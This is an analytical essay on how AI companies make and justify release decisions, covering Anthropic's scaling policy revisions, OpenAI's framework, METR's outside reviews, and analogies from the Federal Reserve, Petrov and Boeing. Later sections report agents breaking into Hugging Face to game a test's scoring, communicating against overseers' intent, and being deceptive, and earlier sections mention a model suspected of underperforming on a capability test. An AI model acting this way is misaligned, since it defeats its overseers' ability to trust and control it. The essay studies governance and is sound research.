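The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided a real test by accident. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nothing from the tapes was kept. In October 1993, after pressure from a congressman, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts of nearly everything they had said. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after a five-year delay. The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

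In 2008 Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan after the change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analysed the transcripts with software that sorts speech by topic. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, for the 19 people who were members when it happened. Because the economy also changed over those eight years, they then compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more of their reputation still to make, so publication should affect them more.

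Members prepared over several weeks for each meeting's discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion, they responded to a proposal from Greenspan. The next table gives the estimated effect of the change on a newer member compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience. The percentages are relative to the average for all members before the change.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
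|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear effect | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear effect | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not estimated | +3.5% |

Newer members also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that these members prepared better but also conformed more. Other members, Greenspan in particular, became more likely to take up topics the newer members raised, which suggests that the newer members had more to contribute than before. Hansen and colleagues therefore think the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity.

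The evidence on dissent is weaker than it looks. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of disagreement from the topics that members talked about, rather than counting disagreements. By that measure, the committee as a whole dissented about as much as before. When they used Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissent, the difference between newer and more experienced members was not statistically significant. The evidence for better preparation also has a weakness. When Hansen and colleagues analysed the data as if the change had happened in October 1990, newer members' use of numbers in discussing the economy rose by a similar amount, although that rise could have been chance.

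The clearest change was that policy discussions became more scripted. The average member spoke 30 per cent more words but asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Some of the drop in questions may be due to staff, who began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993. Hansen and colleagues measured only what members said, so their results don't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

A release committee at an AI company would probably react in some of the same ways, since it is also a small group whose junior members have careers to think about. If the company promised to publish full transcripts, members might bring better evidence but ask fewer awkward questions, and the questions may matter more. The company could instead publish the written case for its decision and keep the discussion confidential. Delaying the transcripts by five years would help less than it did at the Federal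 Reserve, because several generations of models would by then have replaced the one under discussion.

However, confidentiality would not protect junior staff from pressure by others at the meeting. Long before anyone expected the transcripts to become public, a former president of a regional Federal Reserve bank said that a young bank president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors in Washington more mildly. A researcher whose chief executive controls her pay has a similar reason to soften her objections, even if they stay confidential.

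### Reasons that only experts can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that public scrutiny can damage the judgement of even those experts who care nothing for their careers. In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, he starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who must explain themselves to the public will hide their real reasons and invent more acceptable ones. Nguyen fears that experts will stop acting on their real reasons, which would be worse. Experts often have reasons that nobody can appreciate without their training. If they must justify every decision to people who lack it, they will feel pressure to do only what those people can understand, and their expertise will go to waste.

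Suppose a model gets a low score on a test of dangerous skills, but an experienced tester distrusts the score because the model's wrong answers don't look like honest mistakes. Another tester might understand her reason at once. Investors and journalists would see a low score and a company delaying a product on a hunch. If the company expects to have to defend the delay to them, it may decide the score is good enough.

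Nguyen accepts that scrutiny exposes corruption and bias, and he doesn't conclude that experts should work unobserved. He thinks society has to give up either some protection against corruption and bias or some expertise. That protection matters a lot at an AI company, because the experts often own shares in the company they are judging. There may also be less expertise to lose than in an older profession, since few AI safety researchers have had the practice and feedback that make a hunch reliable.

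The company could also have her explain her suspicion to experts instead of the public. Outside reviewers who have run similar tests could look at the strange answers and say whether they share it, so she would have no reason to replace it with something simpler. They would also be the well-informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend, provided they didn't reveal their own view first. But somebody would have to choose the reviewers, the public would have to trust them, and reviewers with the same training as the tester may share her blind spots.

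Nguyen's argument also applies to only part of a release decision. It takes training to see what is odd about a wrong answer, but not to discuss whether a faster research assistant is worth a small chance of helping someone make a weapon. A company that cites expertise as its reason for not explaining that choice is claiming expertise that nobody has. The company could give the reviewers its technical reasons and write a plainer account of the whole decision for the public. O'Neill's worry would apply to the public account, since the company might fill it with reasons that sound good but played no part in the decision. The reviewers would have seen the real reasons, so they could say whether the public account matches them.

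## Rules fixed in advance and the freedom to depart from them

A company that explains a decision after making it can choose reasons that fit the decision. That is harder if the company announced months earlier what it would do. In an if-then commitment, for example, a company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability.

An executive may know that when a rival is about to launch, she will be inclined to read an ambiguous test result generously, and she can use a promise made in advance to protect herself from that temptation. The promise also tells rivals and regulators what to expect from the company, and employees can point to it if the company breaks its word. But the people who write the promise know less than the people who will have to keep it, so they may choose a test that every model soon passes or demand a safeguard that nobody can build.

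### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", and standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In 1992 the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators do this for a rule before anyone drives, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, in the case of a particular driver.

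A rule such as a speed limit takes more work to write than a standard, because legislators have to study the roads before they can set a sensible limit. It is then easier to apply, because drivers can read the limit on a sign and courts only have to compare it with the driver's speed. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when the same situation comes up thousands of times, and that standards suit situations that are rare and varied.

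OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a standard, while a ban on releasing any model that completes more than a fifth of the tasks on a certain test would be a rule. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that standards suit release decisions better, because a company makes few such decisions and each model is different. But an AI company that applies its own standard also judges whether it has met it, unlike a driver accused of speeding. This is a reason to prefer rules, separate from the effort of writing them.

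### A satellite alarm in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where Soviet officers watched for American missiles. The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, which would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. Instead, he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

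He had some reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. But he later said he had thought the odds were about even and had gone with a gut feeling. The satellite's sensors had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Whoever wrote Petrov's instructions had not foreseen this fault, and he could correct for it only because he had, or took, the freedom to use what he knew as an engineer. It is harder to say what would have happened if he had followed the instructions, because his superiors might have doubted the warning too. People also remember him because he was right. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft, and the officer who took their call used his discretion and told them not to worry. He thought the aircraft were American bombers,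 but they were Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor.

Petrov's case also supports discretion only to hold back an irreversible action, as he did when he departed from his instructions and withheld a response. An executive who overrides a failed test to publish a model's weights is using discretion to take an irreversible action. Petrov is a better precedent for an executive who refuses to release a model that has passed every required test. OpenAI came close to this when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deceptive behaviour, for which its framework set no numerical limit.

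### Anthropic's promise

The best-documented attempt to bind an AI company to rules fixed in advance is Anthropic's. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked on the idea of a responsible scaling policy with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs (Anthropic, 2026). For example, a model that knew enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, which include better protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still called the policy a public commitment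 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version, in October 2024, let the company do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is much more likely to happen.

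Some of the detailed rules proved hard to keep. Anthropic (2026), in its running record of changes, admits several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one field to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that none of these lapses had added much risk. The policy's second version doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. These look like reasonable repairs, but they moved the policy from rules towards standards.

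In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time and narrowed the security part of the standard, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but because Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet it, the company will struggle to convince outsiders that it had no other motive.

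The policy changed how Anthropic behaved. Resistance to jailbreaks depends on many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky (2026) believes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have reached its present level of resistance without something very like the policy. Everyone knew that the company had publicly set this goal, so anyone who obstructed it had to explain why. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. By early 2026, according to Williams and Freund, 11 companies had followed Anthropic's example.

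### Goals in place of a promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Its main argument was that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, the stronger security needed to stop governments from stealing the most capable models. Besides the risk reports, the main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

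An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps part of the old promise. The company will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen, and admits it will often lack the information to tell. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund put it, the company started from strict safeguards and could lower them if others had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

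By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals in its roadmap. It had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. Meeting these goals is only weak evidence of the roadmap's influence, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. A better test will be whether Anthropic meets its goal of building a method for attacking its own systems that finds more vulnerabilities than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

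### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewriting, which he had wanted for about a year. His first reason is that the original plan assumed everyone would be able to tell when a model had crossed a line. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear could not show others why they should pause too, and Karnofsky thinks most people would accuse it of crying wolf.

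An if-then rule can work under uncertainty if the company treats a model as dangerous until it has shown otherwise, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. This was practical because the ASL-3 safeguards were achievable without undue burden. Karnofsky thinks the protections expected at higher levels might have required a pause of years, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those levels within two years. RAND says the strongest level of security in its scheme is "currently not possible". The rule therefore failed because the danger was uncertain and caution would have been very burdensome.

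Karnofsky's second reason is that the consequences of crossing a threshold distorted the assessment of risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

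His third reason is that staff work to satisfy the wording of a rule. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes a huge file of weights harder to copy. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of threats.

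Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large stake in a conclusion that lets the company keep going. His claim that people assessing danger felt pressed to find none is the most credible part of his account, because it embarrasses his employer. It supports his view that the old rule had a bad effect, but it also suggests how the company might behave with more freedom, since removing a rule doesn't remove commercial pressure. Staff can now report a high risk without triggering a pause, which should make them more candid, but this protects people only if somebody acts on their reports.

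### Was it ever a promise?

Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. They said that employees had repeatedly compared the policy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One critic recalled more than a dozen such conversations. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of the commitment, and that nobody had expected a "living document" to lose its central idea. They argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can delete the commitment when the time comes to pause.

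Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and is responsible for doing so. He says he never wanted responsible companies to stop alone while others went on, that the early proposals included escape clauses, and that he always expected large changes to a new kind of policy. He also said in reply to critics that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. The critics have the better case on what readers could reasonably believe, because the phrase "public commitment" was at the front of the document and the exception was in a footnote.

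Their claim that a rule binds nobody if its author can rewrite it goes too far, though. Anthropic had to get its board's approval, publish the change and endure the criticism. For more than two years, the prospect of such embarrassment led it to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. Ulysses' mast is still a bad comparison, because his sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was manageable, and withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected the burden to become very heavy. Karnofsky argues that an early, open revision does less harm than abandoning the promise at the last moment, which seems right if the company was never going to keep it. Outsiders learned the truth sooner, but they lost the chance to hold the company to its promise.

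Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Williams and Freund prefer a company that is honest about what it won't do, and they value the risk reports because they cover models that only staff use.

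They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger, and they don't expect a report that admits high risk while defending a release to get the same attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind, for instance a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Their overall verdict depends on how the company carries out the new policy and how its rivals respond.

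### Sixteen members of staff

While the old thresholds were in force, somebody still had to judge whether a model had crossed them. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model reached it, Anthropic had to identify the main ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced those risks.

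Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had crossed it. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them thought better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent. On 10 February Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

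The respondents knew the work better than any outsider, and all 16 agreed. But they worked at the same company, had used the same model and may have owned shares, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 16 independent judges. The wide spread in their productivity estimates also suggests that they had different experiences of the model or different ideas of what to count. Anthropic lowered the stakes by publishing a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had earlier promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Since it was going to write much of the required analysis either way, it had less to gain from a "no".

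Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold for later models. A model meets the new threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises the written case that AI R&D-4 would have required, although its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

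The new threshold soon needed interpretation too. Readers asked whether it meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress they make, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth, in a year. In July the company considered a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down, so the overall rate of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. The decision is defensible, but it means AI could be doing most of the research without any model reaching the threshold.

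### When a rival lowers its safeguards

The main text of OpenAI's framework includes an exception that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first "rigorously confirm" that the danger had changed. It would also have to announce that it was relaxing them and stay more protective than the rival.

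An exception with published conditions is better than one that a company invents under pressure, since outsiders can at least check whether the company made the required announcement. But OpenAI's exception still ties its safeguards to those of a less careful company. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, and a rival released an equally dangerous model whose filters stopped 50 per cent, OpenAI could go down to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. It might also find that this added little risk, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. If several companies reason this way, each change can look harmless even as attackers gain more models to choose from.

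In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became a test of OpenAI's strictest rule, which halts development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. The company paused some internal work on Astra and began monitoring the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

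OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it now needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework. Much of the framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin, and the company no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. Nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework, and the update it had expected to make first was not ready.

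This episode is some evidence that companies follow their own rules. OpenAI slowed valuable work, and Axios reported that it did so because the framework required it. The rule gave less guidance on what to do next, because OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models to be worked out later. Anthropic had likewise left ASL-4 largely undefined. At both companies, the rules were vaguest for the most dangerous models, and staff had to fill them in when the pressure to move quickly was greatest.

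### How much pressure is too much?

A hypothetical example shows when a fixed rule is worth using despite its mistakes. A company must decide whether to release each of 100 models, 20 of which are unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model does 10 units of harm, and blocking a safe one does 1. The company can follow the rule or rely on a judge, who makes better decisions than the rule when left alone but worse ones under commercial pressure.

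| Who decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 4 | 16 | 56 |
| Judge, free of pressure | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| Judge, under pressure | 10 | 4 | 104 |

If pressure is present a share *p* of the time, the judge's average loss is 28 + 76*p*. This is lower than the rule's loss of 56 only if *p* is below 28/76, or about 37 per cent. A judge who does twice as well as the rule without pressure can therefore still be the worse choice for a company that is often under pressure. If the loss from releasing an unsafe model is 100 instead of 10, the limit on *p* falls to about 26 per cent.

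The example assumes that pressure doesn't affect the rule, but Karnofsky's experience contradicts this. Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and may feel the same pressure as the judge. Suppose that under pressure the rule lets through 8 unsafe models and blocks 10 safe ones, for a total loss of 90. The judge is then the better choice if pressure is present less than two-thirds of the time. A rule therefore loses much of its advantage over discretion when its threshold is vague, but not when anyone can check whether a model has crossed it.

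A company can also let the judge block a model that the rule would release, but not release one that the rule would block. Suppose that, without pressure, she catches two of the four unsafe models that the rule misses and wrongly blocks four more safe ones. The loss then falls from 56 to 40. If she never uses the power under pressure, the loss in that case stays at 56. Full discretion then does better only if she is under pressure less than 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's executives have a similar power, as version 3.1 of the company's policy makes clear that they may pause even when the policy does not require it.

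Nobody has measured how often pressure changes a release decision. A company could start by recording every departure from its rules, who asked for it and how close the planned launch was. If nearly all departures near a launch made release easier, the company would have good reason to allow fewer of them.

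## What outside reviewers can and cannot establish

A company that records its own departures from its rules could leave out the awkward ones without anyone outside knowing. It could instead show the whole record to a few qualified outsiders and let them tell the public what they think of it. External review, in which outsiders see more than the public does, is a compromise between asking for trust and publishing everything. The reviewers can check the company's reasons, and everyone else relies on their report. How useful the report is depends on who picked the reviewers, what they saw, how long they had and what they were free to publish.

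### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has published unusually detailed terms for outside reviews of its risk reports. It must commission a review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the redactions are that serious. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the Trust had not demanded one for the August 2026 report and urges it to do so next time.

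Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. Their organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be family members, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them, since they would have a strong reason to please those companies. Anthropic picks the reviewers but needs the Trust's approval.

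The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and fear of leaks doesn't count as a legal reason. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether anything hidden from the public matters to a disagreement between them and Anthropic. Without that assessment, a reader of the public version can't tell whether the missing passages would change her mind.

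Anthropic asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential details, such as a model's size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The 30 days start only after the two executives have approved the report. It then goes to the board and the Trust, and to the reviewers within a week of that. Unless the reviewers saw a draft, they are commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the directors begin theirs. Even then, the executives could go ahead against the reviewers' advice, although the directors, the staff and the public would know.

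About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether the decisions were good. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases did much the same, so the procedural check is worth having only alongside a review of the decisions themselves.

### The survey that wasn't unanimous

METR has done most of the published reviews. Its staff read unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR reached the same verdict on Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

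The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and reported that none of them believed the model had met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". Only 15 staff had therefore answered "no", four of them after revising their first answers. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them,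 but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

A "no" was weak evidence too. The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50 per cent chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR also found a gap in the argument. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation.

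METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. Nobody could have found the miscounted answer by reading the public report, because Anthropic disclosed it only in correspondence with METR. Outside reviewers are well placed to catch such mismatches between a company's summary and the evidence behind it.

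The review had less effect on the decision it concerned. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, and METR began its official review on 6 March. METR (2026) published the result on 8 May in two versions, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. By then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free throughout to tell people it was reviewing the report.

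### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed the arrangement in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions. The older terms applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days later. The three reviewers had seen only the internal risk report.

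On 5 November, METR published two reports based on its deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

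METR therefore knew far more than it had in May, but readers could check less of what it knew. This matters because METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they won't see it. METR did secure the right to say that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

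Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find problems that its own checks missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

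### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. In six days on site, they examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

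The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored so that they could cheat on it, whereas The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. The difference matters to a company trying to prevent a repeat, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

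OpenAI chose the questions and, according to Fortune (2026), asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a separate summary. He lists other matters outside the scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down. They could establish much about what the agents did that week, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it or would prevent the next attack.

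The investigators had so much to read in so little time that they used AI for much of the analysis, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive, although the investigators saw no sign that the failure was deliberate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it commented on the draft. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while editing the report, they knew it might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers disclose this kind of influence, but any reviewer who needs the company's permission to return has the same reason to soften their criticism.

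OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside reviewers' assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR's president also discussed the incident with a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). METR later tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found gaps, and OpenAI changed its practice.

### When Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

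None of these reviewers could have stopped a release. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

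The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because it could hardly hire enough engineers who know every aircraft as well as its makers do. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in this system, who were supposed to represent the regulator but were on Boeing's payroll.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

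A House of Representatives committee was more severe in September 2020, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if MCAS malfunctioned, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten, and he considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that they had told the agency. It also described disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including one over the MAX's rudder cables.

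The inquiries reached different conclusions about delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary defended it as effective in January 2020, and Congress kept it but required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing chooses for the work. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, since nearly all the people who best understand an unreleased model work for its developer.

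METR is in a better position than the FAA in one way, because Anthropic doesn't employ METR's reviewers. But like the FAA, METR depends on the company to tell it what exists and what matters. The FAA could legally refuse a certificate, but that power was little use against a danger the agency had not understood.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document how they make safety decisions, and that third parties audit companies' governance as well as their finished models. It cites research finding that Japan's nuclear industry, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, met formal requirements while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An auditor who reads only the final safety case would probably miss that kind of failure.

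To persuade companies to cooperate, Kierans and colleagues suggest copying a 1957 US law that limits how much nuclear operators must pay after an accident. A developer with certified safety practices would get a similar limit, which would give companies a strong reason to submit to audits. But if a certified developer's model caused a catastrophe, the limit would not reduce the harm, and some victims might go uncompensated.

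METR made a narrower proposal in 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. It said that AI companies should log every case in which their agents misbehave, and that independent researchers should investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. The researchers would ask what motivated the agents and how training produced that motive. OpenAI's terms fell well short of this because they excluded the earlier incidents in training.

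A reviewer can also examine several companies at once, which makes it harder for any one company to dictate the terms of the review. METR did this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed. None of them had editorial control over the conclusions, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

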